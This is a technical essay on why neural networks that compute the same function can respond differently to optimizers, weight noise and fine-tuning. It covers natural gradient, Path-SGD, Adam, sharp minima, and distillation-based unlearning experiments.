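The earlier sections mostly used gradient descent as the update rule. But a response belongs to a network and a rule together, so whether it is constant along a fibre depends on both. The two rescaled units (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) show how much the rule matters. Both compute ReLU(x), and both take one step of size 0.1 on x = 1 with target 2. Their outputs at x = 1 are then:

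| Rule | Balanced unit | Unbalanced unit |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1.21 | 11.011 |
| Adam, first step | 1.21 | 2.02 |
| Natural gradient descent | 1.1025 | 1.1000 |
| Path-SGD | 1.21 | 1.21 |

### Measuring a step by the change in the function

Gradient descent moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest for a given distance in weight space. But steps of the same length in weight space can change the function by different amounts. Raising w by 0.1 raises the balanced unit's output by 0.1 and the unbalanced unit's by only 0.01. Natural gradient descent, which Shun-ichi Amari proposed, instead measures the distance between output functions. It computes how the function should change and then searches for a weight change that produces this.

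For the two units, take the distance to be the change in output at x = 1. The loss ½(z − 2)² has slope −1 at z = 1, so a step of size 0.1 should raise the output by 0.1. To first order, any weight change with vΔw + wΔv = 0.1 does this, and the smallest one is

(Δw, Δv) = 0.1 · (v, w) / (w² + v²)

In the balanced unit both weights rise by 0.05, and the output becomes 1.05² = 1.1025. In the unbalanced unit w rises by about 0.0001 and v by about 0.01, which gives 1.1000. The divisor w² + v² is the tangent kernel K(1,1), so dividing by it cancels the factor that made the two units respond differently to gradient descent. The remaining gap comes from the product ΔwΔv, which is second-order in the step size, so reducing the step to 0.01 shrinks the gap from 0.0025 to 0.000025. With very small steps both outputs follow dz/dt = 2 − z, which contains no constant from the starting weights.

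The result also depends on which inputs are used to measure the distance between outputs. In the earlier network with two products, both equal to 1, the training input is (1, 1) and the target is 4. If the distance covers only that input, a step of size 0.1 should raise the output there by 0.2, and the smallest weight change that does this splits the increase between the products according to the kernel. If all weights are 1, each product rises by about 0.1. If the second pair of weights is (10, 0.1) instead, the products rise by about 0.004 and 0.196, so the two networks still respond differently on other inputs. If the distance is instead the mean squared difference in outputs over uncorrelated inputs of unit variance, both products rise by about 0.2 in both networks, and with very small steps both networks end with products (2, 2). A natural gradient computed from the training inputs alone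 therefore equalizes the response only on those inputs, at least when the network has more weights than it needs to fit them.

### Where the natural gradient still needs the weights

Van Oostrum, Müller and Ay (2022), in *Invariance Properties of the Natural Gradient in Overparametrised Systems*, worked out when the cancellation holds for models with more weights than their functions need. Small weight changes can move the function only in directions spanned by the columns of the parameter Jacobian. They proved that the natural gradient moves the function along the ideal direction projected onto this span. The projection loses nothing if two conditions hold. First, the function must be a non-singular point, meaning that the functions the architecture can compute form a smooth surface around it. Second, the Jacobian's columns must span every direction within that surface.

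If two weight settings with the same function both meet these conditions, their functions change identically to first order. For rescaled copies, the span doesn't have to be complete. Rescaling is a smooth, invertible change of coordinates on the weights, and a second theorem shows that any such change leaves the span the same.

The silent unit v·ReLU(wx), with v = 0, breaks both conditions. This architecture can compute multiples of ReLU(x) when w is positive and multiples of ReLU(−x) when w is negative, and these two lines of functions cross at zero. The settings (w, v) = (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 0) all compute zero on every input. Suppose each takes one training step of size 0.1 on x = 1 with target 1. The first can move along ReLU(x), so its output rises to 0.1. The second can move only along ReLU(−x), which is zero at x = 1, so its output stays at 0. The third has a parameter Jacobian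 of zero, so it can't move at all.

Van Oostrum and colleagues illustrate the same failures with a curve that crosses itself and with a parametrization whose derivatives miss some directions. They also prove that any rule that moves the function at all must depend on the parametrization in at least one such case. Random weights rarely land exactly on a crossing. The earlier pair of networks for ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x) is a different kind of exception. One network can tilt its function between 0 and 1, but the other can only shift it up or down there, and no choice of distance lets the second network tilt it.

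The full method also needs a very large matrix, with one row and one column per weight. For a model with 774 million weights, that is about 6 × 10¹⁷ entries. Practical versions approximate this matrix, and an approximation might not preserve the invariance.

### Removing only the rescaling

Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015), in *Path-SGD*, set a narrower goal: if two ReLU networks are rescaled copies of each other, they should still be rescaled copies after every step. Their rule divides the gradient for each weight by a number γ. To compute γ, take every path from input to output that uses the weight, multiply the other weights along the path, square the product and add up the results. (This is the version they tested; the paper defines a family of such rules.)

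In the one-unit network γ is v² for the weight w and w² for the weight v. The updates are therefore −ηℓ′/v and −ηℓ′/w. With a step of 0.1, the balanced unit moves to (1.1, 1.1) and the unbalanced one to (11, 0.11). Every weight grows by 10%, and both outputs are exactly 1.21. In general, the new output is

z − 2ηℓ′ + (ηℓ′)²/z

which contains z but neither w nor v. Unlike the natural gradient, Path-SGD gives equal responses for steps of any size. It breaks down for the silent unit, where γ is zero, and does nothing about other differences within a fibre, such as which side of its boundary a unit is active on.

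Neyshabur and colleagues tested Path-SGD on four image sets, using networks with two hidden layers of 4,000 units. To unbalance a network, they picked a hidden unit at random 2,000 times, each time multiplying its incoming weights by ten times a random factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same amount. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples, did far worse from the unbalanced start than from the balanced one, and so did AdaGrad. In many cases their errors were too large to fit on the plots. Path-SGD's curves were identical from both starts. The paper describes choosing a step size for each data set but doesn't make clear whether the unbalanced networks got their own, so a badly chosen step size might explain part of the gap for SGD and AdaGrad. Path-SGD adds little computation, about as much as processing one more example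 per batch.

The survey by Zhao and colleagues lists other methods with the same aim, including G-SGD, which runs gradient descent directly on the products of weights along a basic set of paths. Lebeurrier and colleagues change the starting point of training instead of the rule.

### Adam and the fine-tuning of language models

Adam only partly cancels the effect of rescaling, because it corrects for the size of the gradients but not the size of the weights. It divides each gradient entry by its typical recent size, so on the first step it moves every weight by the full step size, however large or small the gradient. With a step size of 0.1, the unbalanced unit goes from (10, 0.1) to (10.1, 0.2), and its output roughly doubles because v has doubled.

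*Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) proves that this defect is general. Suppose a rule updates each weight matrix using only that matrix's own gradients. Doubling a matrix and halving its partner halves the first matrix's gradient. For the two networks to stay equivalent, the step on the doubled matrix would have to double, so the rule would have to take a larger step when the gradient is smaller. Gradient descent takes a smaller step and Adam takes about the same one, so neither keeps the networks equivalent. Neither does Lion, which uses only the signs of its averaged gradients. AdamW, which is Adam with a separate weight-decay term, would keep them equivalent only if, for every doubled weight, someone doubled the learning rate and halved the weight decay and the small stabilizing constant. The theorem doesn't apply to Path-SGD, which also uses the weights of other layers.

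Unlike plain gradient descent, Adam also treats rotated copies of an attention head differently, because it scales each entry of the gradient separately. If the gradient for two weights is (1, 0), Adam's first step is proportional to (1, 0). If the weights are rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (0.71, 0.71), but Adam's first step is now proportional to (1, 1), which is 41% longer.

The number of possible rotations depends on the architecture. *GaugeQuant* (2026) shows that the value–output weights allow any rotation, as long as heads that share values also share the rotation. Rotary position embeddings, which many current language models use to encode word order, restrict the query–key weights to one angle for each pair of dimensions. A head with 64 dimensions therefore has 32 angles instead of 2,016.

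Some recent work tries to remove this dependence on the weights. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) proposes that when a symmetry transforms a layer's weights, the optimizer's update should transform in the same way. *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (2026) changes the network instead. In energy-conserving descent, an optimizer modelled on frictionless motion, rotational symmetry creates conserved quantities that can block progress. Adding fixed, untrained biases to the queries and values removes the symmetry, so rotated copies of the weights no longer compute the same function.

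Low-rank fine-tuning has the same problem. In LoRA, replacing B with BM and A with M⁻¹A leaves the product BA unchanged for any invertible M. *LoRA Done RITE* (2024) calls an optimizer transformation-invariant if it makes the same change to the product for every such pair, and shows that most common optimizers fail this test even when M is a single number. *AltLoRA* (2025) proves invariance for its own rule, including momentum, by using projections that depend only on the product. But the proof holds only if the product determines the row space of A, which it doesn't at the usual start, where B is zero. To first order, the first change to the product is then ΔB·A, whose rows are always combinations of the rows of A. Two random choices of A therefore allow different first steps under any rule, even though, like the incoming weights of a silent unit, A has no effect on the network's function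 at the start.

Kim's earlier figures for rescaled attention heads covered only one gradient step, but the newer paper covers whole training runs. In one experiment, Kim trained a model with 124 million weights for 10,000 steps, reset the optimizer, and then trained both the original and a rescaled copy for 5,000 more steps. The rescaling factor grew with depth and reached about 100 in the last of 24 layers. Rescaling changed the validation loss by less than 0.0001 at the restart. Over seven repetitions, final perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) averaged 20.84 for the original and 24.62 for the copy.

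A second experiment fine-tuned the public GPT-2 model with 774 million weights. Kim divided the query weights by 8, multiplied the key weights by 8 and ran 200 AdamW updates. Kim also fine-tuned a balanced copy in the same way. The two models' most likely next tokens differed at 7.3% of held-out positions. Kim ran each condition only once, and a difference doesn't always mean worse predictions. In a smaller GPT-2 model, the rescaled copy ended with slightly better ones.

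As a remedy, Kim also proposes balancing each pair of matrices before fine-tuning, by rescaling them so that they have equal norms (the square root of the sum of squared entries). The original network and a rescaled copy then have the same weights, so with a fresh optimizer they train identically, as they did in the GPT-2 runs. Balancing followed by AdamW is itself an update rule, and its response doesn't depend on these rescalings, although AdamW's alone does. Balancing doesn't remove differences due to rotations.

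### Does ordinary training choose the scales?

If training always ended at the same member of a fibre, the function would predict the response without any special rule. Weight decay pushes in this direction. For a positive product z = wv, the penalty w² + v² is smallest when w = v, where it equals 2z, the representation cost of the function. With a penalty of (λ/2)(w² + v²) and very small steps, the difference d = w² − v² is no longer conserved:

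dd/dt = −2λd

So d decays exponentially, whatever the data. Once d is effectively zero, the kernel K(1,1) = √(d² + 4z²) is 2z, so the function determines how the unit learns. The same is true of an identifiable ReLU network once the constants of all its units have decayed to zero, because the function then also determines the scales, and therefore every weight up to reordering of the units.

But the decay can be slow. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, removing 99% of d takes about 230,000 steps. Kim also points out that a decay step shrinks both weights by the same factor, so it doesn't change their ratio. The gradient steps that restore the product balance the weights, because they add more to the smaller one. Rotation doesn't change the sum of squares, so weight decay doesn't favor one rotated copy over another, which matters if the next fine-tuning run uses Adam.

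Random noise in the gradients also moves the weights along the fibre. In the one-unit example, each step of finite size multiplies d by 1 − (ηℓ′)². When training uses the full data set, ℓ′ goes to zero and d stops changing, but if each step uses one random example with a noisy label, ℓ′ keeps fluctuating and d keeps shrinking. With errors of about 1 and a step size of 0.01, d falls to 1% of its starting value in about 46,000 steps, even without weight decay.

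In *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024) turned this into a general theorem about SGD that covers rescaling and the matrix symmetry that replaces UW with (UM)(M⁻¹W). Along each direction of such a symmetry, noise on some weights raises the formerly conserved quantity and noise on others lowers it. Except in special cases, the two effects balance at exactly one point, called the noise equilibrium, and the weights drift towards it from either side. This point can lie at infinity. When a normalization layer cancels the overall size of some weights, noise makes those weights grow without limit unless weight decay counteracts the growth.

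The noise equilibrium generally differs from the point that weight decay leads to. In a two-layer linear network, its position depends on how the inputs and the label noise vary. If both vary equally in every direction and there is no weight decay, the ratio of the first layer's sum of squared weights to the second's equals the ratio of inputs to outputs. With 40 inputs and 10 outputs, the first layer's sum is four times the second's, whereas weight decay would make them equal. Predicting the response from the function therefore also requires knowing the earlier training rule and the data. Even then, the equilibrium for deep linear networks leaves the rotations between layers undetermined.

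Ziyin and colleagues found in matrix factorization experiments that SGD reached the predicted solutions, while full-batch gradient descent from the same starting point ended more than ten times as far off in scale. They also trained a two-layer tanh network to reproduce noisy 40-dimensional inputs. Although tanh has no exact rescaling symmetry, the hidden features still matched the linear prediction well under SGD, but not under gradient descent.

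The drift gets faster with a larger learning rate and slower with a larger batch. When the noise is weak, the drift becomes noticeable only after the model has reached a minimum, and it stops if the model fits every example exactly. The theory is for SGD, but developers usually train language models with Adam or similar optimizers.

### Scales in trained language models

Kim's rescaling experiments test fairly directly whether language-model training erases the scales the weights start with. Kim rescaled a model with 297 million weights before training, which multiplied the ratio between paired norms by about 240,000 in the deepest layer. After 12,000 AdamW steps, the largest ratio between query and key norms was still about 1,800. Perplexity averaged 111 over three runs, compared with about 25.5 for models without the rescaling. Weight decay had little time to act. It could have removed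 at most 38% of d in that many steps, according to the one-unit formula, which is only a rough guide for AdamW.

A model is only rescaled this drastically on purpose, so the scales that arise in ordinary training matter more. Kim found that they vary from model to model. In Pythia 410M, a public language model with 410 million weights, the query and key norms start out nearly equal, but during pre-training one becomes roughly six times the other in the most extreme deep layer. In Pythia 1B they stay within about 4% of each other. Unequal norms are consistent with the noise theorem, because the equilibrium need not be balanced, but they show that a trained model doesn't always sit at the point of smallest norm.

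The GPT-2 experiment shows how much error that assumption can introduce. Besides the deliberately rescaled copy, Kim fine-tuned the model from its released weights and compared it with the balanced copy. After 200 updates, the two models' most likely tokens differed at 0.65% of positions, less than a tenth of the difference after the deliberate rescaling. In this model, balanced query and key scales therefore gave nearly the same response as the real ones. But the balanced copy kept everything else about the original weights, so the figure measures the error from not knowing the scales, not the error from knowing only the function.

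## Is tolerance to weight noise fixed by the function?

The two rescaled units from earlier, (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), both compute ReLU(x) but tolerate random weight noise very differently. The smoothness of a function therefore can't by itself determine how easily noise damages it. Tolerance depends on the weights even though random noise has no preferred direction, unlike fine-tuning, which moves the weights in a direction that depends on the new data.

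### How large the disturbance is

Suppose each weight θⱼ receives independent noise εⱼ with mean zero and variance s². To first order, the output at x changes by

Δf(x) ≈ Σⱼ εⱼ · ∂f(x)/∂θⱼ

The variances of independent terms add up, so

variance of Δf(x) ≈ s² Σⱼ (∂f(x)/∂θⱼ)² = s²K(x,x)

The tangent kernel, which gives the effect of a small gradient step, therefore also gives the effect of small noise. For s = 0.01, the two units compare as follows:

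| | Balanced | Unbalanced |
|---|---|---|
| Output at x = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| K(1,1) | 2 | 100.01 |
| Standard deviation of the output | 0.014 | 0.100 |

The exact variance for a single unit is s²K(1,1) + s⁴, provided the noise doesn't make the incoming weight negative. The s⁴ term is only 10⁻⁸ here. Nearly all of the unbalanced unit's error comes from its outgoing weight, because noise of 0.01 is a tenth of that weight's size.

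The function does set a lower limit on the effect of weight noise. The kernel is at least 2|z|, where z is the output, because K(1,1) = √(d² + 4z²). With this noise, the output of a single unit that computes ReLU(x) therefore has a standard deviation of at least 0.014 at x = 1. The balanced unit reaches this minimum, and the function sets no upper limit. As shown earlier, irreducible tanh networks can't vary their noise tolerance in this way without changing their function.

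Tolerance also depends on the type of noise. If the noise on each weight is proportional to the weight's size, as it roughly is when rounding to floating-point numbers, the output variance becomes s² Σⱼ (θⱼ · ∂f(x)/∂θⱼ)². Rescaling multiplies a weight and divides its derivative by the same factor, so both units now have a standard deviation of 0.014. By contrast, pruning every weight below 0.5 would reduce the unbalanced unit's output to zero and leave the balanced unit unchanged. Networks with the same function can still differ in their tolerance to proportional noise. For example, splitting a unit into two copies, each with half the outgoing weight, halves the variance because the copies' errors partly cancel.

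### Sharp and flat minima

Researchers usually discuss noise tolerance under the name of sharpness. A minimum of the loss is sharp if the loss rises quickly as the weights move away from it, and flat if it rises slowly. One measure is the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight. For the squared loss (1/2n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², the second derivative for weight θⱼ is

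(1/n) Σᵢ [(∂f(xᵢ)/∂θⱼ)² + (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) · ∂²f(xᵢ)/∂θⱼ²]

If the network fits every example exactly, the second term is zero. Adding up over the weights then gives

trace = (1/n) Σᵢ K(xᵢ,xᵢ)

*On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (Ma and Ying, 2021) uses this trace to measure "flatness", although a larger value means a sharper minimum. Small noise raises the expected loss by ½s² times the trace. If the only training example is x = 1 with target 1, both units fit it perfectly, and noise with s = 0.01 raises the first unit's expected loss by 0.0001 and the second's by 0.005.

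Researchers became interested in sharpness because flat minima seemed to generalize better. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) objected in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that the symmetries of a ReLU network let one build equivalent networks with arbitrarily sharper minima. The unit (1000, 0.001), for example, still computes ReLU(x), but its trace is a million. Equivalent networks make the same predictions on new data, so sharpness can't by itself explain why one network generalizes and another doesn't.

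Ma and Ying accept that a network can generalize well without being at a flat minimum, but they point out that flatness could still be sufficient for good generalization. The lower limit for the single unit makes this plausible. Rescaling can raise the trace without limit but can't lower it below 2|z|, so a small trace rules out some functions, even though little can be inferred about the function from a large one.

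Deeper networks have a similar limit, which depends on the architecture as well as the function. According to *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024), a minimum can be arbitrarily sharp if one layer's weights are small enough, but its sharpness has a lower bound that grows in proportion to depth. Sharpness here is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which equals the trace when there is one output and one training example. For example, in a chain of L positive weights with product 1, the kernel at x = 1 is the sum of 1/θⱼ². Its smallest value is L, reached when every weight is 1. So the most noise-tolerant way to compute ReLU(x) has a kernel of 2 with two weights and 10 with ten.

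Training also rules out some of the sharpest settings. Near a perfect fit to one example, each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies a small output error by about 1 − ηK(x,x), so the error grows if ηK(x,x) exceeds 2. A network that settles at zero error with a step size of 0.1 must therefore have a kernel of at most 20 at its training example. Noise with s = 0.01 then gives its output there a standard deviation of at most 0.045. This bound excludes the unbalanced unit, but deriving it requires knowing how the network was trained as well as its function. Ma and Ying extend this kind of analysis to SGD, where the random choice of examples makes the conditions stricter.

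### Do input Jacobians help?

The input Jacobian depends only on the function, so it would be convenient if it predicted noise tolerance. There is a real connection, because the first layer multiplies its weights by the input. Let W be the matrix of first-layer weights, and let p list the derivatives of the output with respect to the hidden units' inputs, Wx. For a network with one output, the chain rule gives

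∇_W f(x) = p xᵀ and ∇ₓ f(x) = Wᵀp

The norm of the first is exactly ‖p‖·‖x‖. The norm of the second is at most ‖W‖·‖p‖, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Eliminating ‖p‖ gives the bound of Ma and Ying:

‖∇ₓ f(x)‖ ≤ (‖W‖ / ‖x‖) · ‖∇_W f(x)‖

The squared first-layer gradient is one part of K(x,x), so the bound also says that

K(x,x) ≥ (‖x‖ · ‖∇ₓ f(x)‖ / ‖W‖)²

If a network's output changes steeply with its input and its first-layer weights are moderate, it must be sensitive to weight noise. Ma and Ying average the inequality behind this result over the training data to show that a flat minimum implies small input gradients at the training examples, as long as the first-layer weights are not too large and no input is too close to zero. They argue that this is why flat minima help with generalization and with resistance to adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered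 slightly to cause errors.

The inequality doesn't fix the noise response, because it contains ‖W‖, which the function doesn't determine. Both rescaled units have slope 1 at x = 1. The lower bound on the kernel is 1 for the balanced unit and 0.01 for the unbalanced one, but the actual values are 2 and 100.01. Noise therefore disturbs the unbalanced unit more, even though its bound is lower. A small input gradient doesn't guarantee tolerance to noise either. The silent unit (5, 0) has an input gradient of zero everywhere, but its kernel at x = 1 is 25.

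Ma and Ying trained fully connected networks on FashionMNIST clothing images and VGG-11 networks on CIFAR-10, using SGD with various learning rates and batch sizes. In practice, the average sizes of the weight and input gradients were still strongly correlated across the trained networks, and both tended to be small when learning rates were large and batches were small. These networks had different functions, but their similar training probably left their layers with similar scales. Within a fibre there would be no such correlation, because all the networks compute the same function and so have the same input gradients. Input Jacobians may therefore be useful for comparing networks trained with the same recipe, but they can't distinguish a network from its rescaled copy.

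### Noise in the inputs and noise in the weights

The response to input noise ξ is f(x + ξ) − f(x). One can measure it by querying the network, so the function determines it. Braun, Grant and Saxe worked out how the response to weight noise differs in *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025), for two-layer linear networks, W₂W₁x, trained on P examples to the lowest possible squared error.

Let c be the loss without noise, which is the same for all these solutions, and let ‖·‖² stand for the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If every input coordinate receives independent noise of variance σ², the expected loss is

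c + (σ²/2) · ‖W₂W₁‖²

Only the end-to-end matrix W₂W₁ appears. If every weight receives independent noise of variance s² instead, the expected loss is

c + (s²/2P) · [‖X‖²‖W₂‖² + m‖W₁X‖² + s²mh‖X‖²]

where X is the table of training inputs, m is the number of outputs and h is the number of hidden units. The layers now appear separately, so two networks with the same end-to-end matrix can have different losses. The first two terms in the brackets add up the tangent kernel over the examples and outputs, as in the first-order result. The last term comes from noise in one layer multiplying noise in the other. Because the network is linear in each layer, the formula is exact for noise of any size. (The main theorem of Braun and colleagues gives the two layers different noise variances, which simplifies the part that depends on the weights to ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖².)

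The function still determines the best possible tolerance to weight noise. With those simplified variances, the smallest value of ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² for given outputs is twice the sum of the singular values of the matrix of outputs on the training data. This minimum extends the limit 2|z| to matrices. It is a representation cost, which is the smallest value of a quantity computed from the weights, taken over all weights that produce the same outputs.

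Braun and colleagues found that networks that tolerate weight noise as well as possible have hidden layers whose geometry is fixed by the task, up to rotation, whereas networks that tolerate input noise as well as possible can have almost any hidden activations. To illustrate this, the researchers chose weights for a 16-item classification task so that the hidden activations formed a picture of an elephant while the outputs stayed correct. A network's success on its task, or even its resistance to noisy inputs, is therefore weak evidence about how well it will withstand damage to its weights.

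### The test on handwritten digits

No such formula exists for ReLU networks, so Braun and colleagues ran an experiment. They trained networks with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST from eight random initializations with small weights. They then changed the weights in four ways and measured the test error under input noise and under weight noise.

Only three of the four changes preserve the function on every input, although the researchers describe all four as preserving it. "Scaling" rescales every hidden unit by the same constant. "Nuisance" adds hidden units with random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights. "Duplication" copies each hidden unit and halves the outgoing weights of the original and the copy. The fourth, "input-null", adds to the first-layer weights in directions that never occur in the data, such as the weights from a pixel that is black in every image. It preserves the outputs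 on observed inputs, but not on an image in which that pixel is white.

A single unit can show what each change should do. Suppose it has inputs x₁ and x₂, an incoming weight of 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, and an outgoing weight of 1. In the data, x₂ is always zero. At the input (1, 0), the table gives the kernel, which measures the effect of weight noise, and the variance of the output when both inputs receive small noise of variance σ².

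| Change | Agrees with the original on | Kernel | Variance from input noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2 | σ² |
| Scale by 10 | every input | 100.01 | σ² |
| Add a unit with weights 1 and 0 | every input | 3 | σ² |
| Duplicate the unit | every input | 2.5 | σ² |
| Raise the weight for x₂ to 3 | observed inputs | 2 | 10σ² |

The extra unit matters because noise makes its outgoing weight nonzero, which lets its activation reach the output.

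The MNIST networks followed the same pattern. Under input noise, only the input-null change, which alters the function outside the data, made the test error worse. Under weight noise, that change had no effect, but the networks with the other three changes, which preserve the function on every input, deteriorated faster than the original. Of these three, the duplicated networks deteriorated less than the others, which Braun and colleagues attribute to averaging across the copies.

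Two of those changes also add hidden units, so the resulting networks have a different architecture from the original. This makes little difference, because one could add the same number of units to the original with all their weights at zero. Such units don't change the tangent kernel, so small noise would affect the enlarged original almost exactly as it affects the original. The experiment shows that networks with the same function can differ in noise tolerance, but it doesn't show how much they differ when they come from ordinary training, because scaling can make a network as fragile as the experimenter likes.

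### The same picture from different networks

In all these examples, someone deliberately changed the weights of one network. Kumar, Clune and colleagues instead compared networks that had reached almost the same function in different ways in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025). Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel draws a picture. The picture shows the network's output across its whole input space, at the resolution of the pixel grid.

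Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked and letting the site mutate the underlying networks. Kumar and colleagues converted three of them, which draw a skull, a butterfly and an apple, into standard layered networks that perform the same computations. For each picture, they then gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent for 100,000 steps to reproduce the picture at 256 × 256 pixels.

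To compare the networks, they varied one weight at a time and looked at how the picture changed. In the evolved skull, changing certain weights opened the mouth or made one eye wink, and most changes kept the face symmetric. In the trained skull, changing a weight distorted the picture and nearly always broke the symmetry. The butterfly and apple gave similar results. Changing one weight in the evolved apple swung the stem from side to side and left the rest of the picture the same.

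Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks' internal organization a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network computes one regularity, such as the symmetry of a face, in several separate places, and "entangled" means that features which should vary independently affect each other. They hypothesize that conventional training tends to produce such representations even when the outputs are right. The evolved networks come close to the opposite, a unified factored representation.

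The match between the networks is close but not exact. Kumar and colleagues call the two skulls "effectively identical", and Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, call the outputs of the butterfly pair "nearly identical". Different raw outputs can also give the same colour, because the conversion to colours clips the saturation and ignores the sign of the brightness. The earlier tanh example showed that two networks with almost indistinguishable outputs can differ greatly in how sensitive they are to their weights. The skulls therefore can't show that two networks with exactly the same function respond differently, though the balanced and unbalanced units do show this for a far simpler function.

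The comparison also provides little evidence about noise tolerance in the sense of s²K(x,x), because it concerns whether a change looks coherent, not how large it is. The researchers judged coherence by eye. They chose the published examples to show both methods at their best while staying representative, and they released the full set. They also varied random combinations of weights within a column of a layer's weight matrix, since single-weight changes could mislead if the trained network's features were spread across many weights. The contrast remained, which makes it unlikely that they looked at the wrong weights. However, these tests changed weights within one layer, whereas random noise disturbs all the layers at once.

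### Measuring coherence

The tangent kernel K can be used to measure coherence. Under small weight noise, the errors at two inputs x and x′ have covariance s²K(x,x′). If noise preserves the symmetry of a face, the errors at mirror-image pixels must be nearly equal, so their correlation is close to 1.

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, use the function |x| as a simple example of symmetry. A hand-built network can represent it so that one weight sets the slope on both sides. The following two networks do this. Each has two hidden units that handle positive and negative x, a third that adds them up, and an output weight:

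f(x) = k · ReLU(u₁ ReLU(w₁x) + u₂ ReLU(w₂x))

| | Network G | Network H |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ and w₂ | 1 and −1 | 3.16 and −3.16 |
| u₁ and u₂ | 1 and 1 | 3.16 and 3.16 |
| k | 1 | 0.1 |
| K(1,1) | 3 | 100.2 |
| K(1,−1) | 1 | 100 |
| Standard deviation at x = 1, for s = 0.01 | 0.017 | 0.100 |
| Correlation between errors at 1 and −1 | 0.33 | 0.998 |

G and H are rescaled copies, so both compute |x| on every input. In H, nearly all of the error comes from k, which changes both slopes together, so a noisy copy of H is still almost perfectly symmetric. A noisy copy of G is less symmetric, but its errors are about six times smaller. Smaller errors therefore don't imply better symmetry, and the function determines neither the size of the errors nor how much symmetry remains.

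But rescaling probably doesn't explain the skulls. In both G and H, changing k alone keeps the function symmetric, whereas Kumar and colleagues report that changing any weight in the trained skull produces meaningless distortions. This suggests that the networks' computations are structured differently, and no choice of scales would remove that difference.

The choice between evolution and gradient descent doesn't fully explain the difference, and Kumar and colleagues don't blame gradient descent as such. Sheppard and colleagues trained networks by gradient descent with an extra penalty for hidden activations that a second network couldn't easily compress and reconstruct. On the butterfly, this produced much more regular hidden activations than ordinary training did, with almost the same output. Lehman and Stanley found that networks with unified representations forgot less when fine-tuning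 covered only part of the input space, provided the new pattern suited the representation.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models also have fractured representations, but their evidence for this is behavioral. In their tests, GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials, but failed all three with chickens, ducks and geese. This may well reflect separate internal procedures for the same sum. But the failure is visible in the outputs, so it is part of the function, and another model with the same function would make the same mistake whatever its weights.

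## When networks agree only on the data, does their behaviour elsewhere explain how they fine-tune?

Networks that agree on every input are usually constructed deliberately, for example by rescaling a unit. Two separately trained language models can at best give nearly the same outputs on the text used to compare them. If they then respond differently to the same fine-tuning, differences in their outputs on untested text might explain why, without reference to their weights. The most direct evidence comes from machine unlearning, which tries to remove a capability, or the influence of certain data, from a trained model.

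### Two models that imitate a third

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a language model with 100 million weights on two billion tokens, half English and half Korean. They trained another model with the same architecture on English only, and they call it the oracle because it behaves as the bilingual model should after perfectly unlearning Korean.

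They then used distillation, which trains one model (the student) to reproduce the output probabilities of another (the teacher). The oracle was the teacher for two students. One was the bilingual model, and the other was a fresh model with random weights. The loss was the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence

Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y))

where p(y) is the probability the oracle gives to the next token y, q(y) is the student's probability, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The text for this step was half English and half Korean, so both students also learned to copy the oracle's predictions on Korean. The divergence fell towards zero for both.

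Finally, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned all three models on Korean. The bilingual student relearned it quickly, while the fresh student learned it about as slowly as the oracle did. The pattern held at every learning rate they tried, so a badly chosen step size doesn't explain it. An experiment on arithmetic gave the same result:

| | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 100 million | 300 million |
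| Original model's training data | English and Korean | English and all four operations |
| Oracle's training data | English | English, addition and subtraction |
| Original model's level before distillation | loss of 3.47 on Korean | 87% correct on multiplication and division |
| Data for distillation | English and Korean, 1:1 | all four operations and English, 1:3 |
| Student that relearned faster | the original model | the original model |

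### Stored in the weights or visible in the outputs?

Lee and colleagues conclude that training can greatly change a model's behaviour while leaving its underlying capabilities intact. In a personal essay, *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, Lee writes that the bilingual student relearned quickly because its weights already encoded Korean, and the optimizer only had to reconnect that structure to the outputs. He adds in a footnote that he has no formal argument for why this must be true.

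Alternatively, the bilingual student's outputs may still have contained traces of Korean. The students matched the oracle only approximately, on average, and on one mixture of text. A small average divergence can hide a large difference in the probabilities that matter for relearning. For example, suppose the oracle gives the correct next token in a Korean text a probability of 0.0001, and the bilingual student gives it 0.001 and reduces all other probabilities in proportion. The divergence at that point is only 0.0007, which would look like zero on a plot, but the student's loss on the correct token is 2.3 lower than the oracle's. Forward divergence weights each token by the oracle's probability, so differences on tokens with very low probability under the oracle barely affect it. Many correct Korean tokens probably have very low probability under a model that was never trained on Korean.

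A head start of this size would not speed up relearning much, though. Suppose the other logits stay fixed and the logit of the correct token rises at a rate of 1 minus its current probability. Reaching a probability of 0.5 then takes 10.2 units of time when starting from 0.0001 and 7.9 when starting from 0.001, so a starting probability ten times higher saves less than a quarter of the time. To explain a much larger gap, the difference in outputs would have to be large enough to be visible in the Korean loss before fine-tuning, or the two models' tangent kernels would have to differ.

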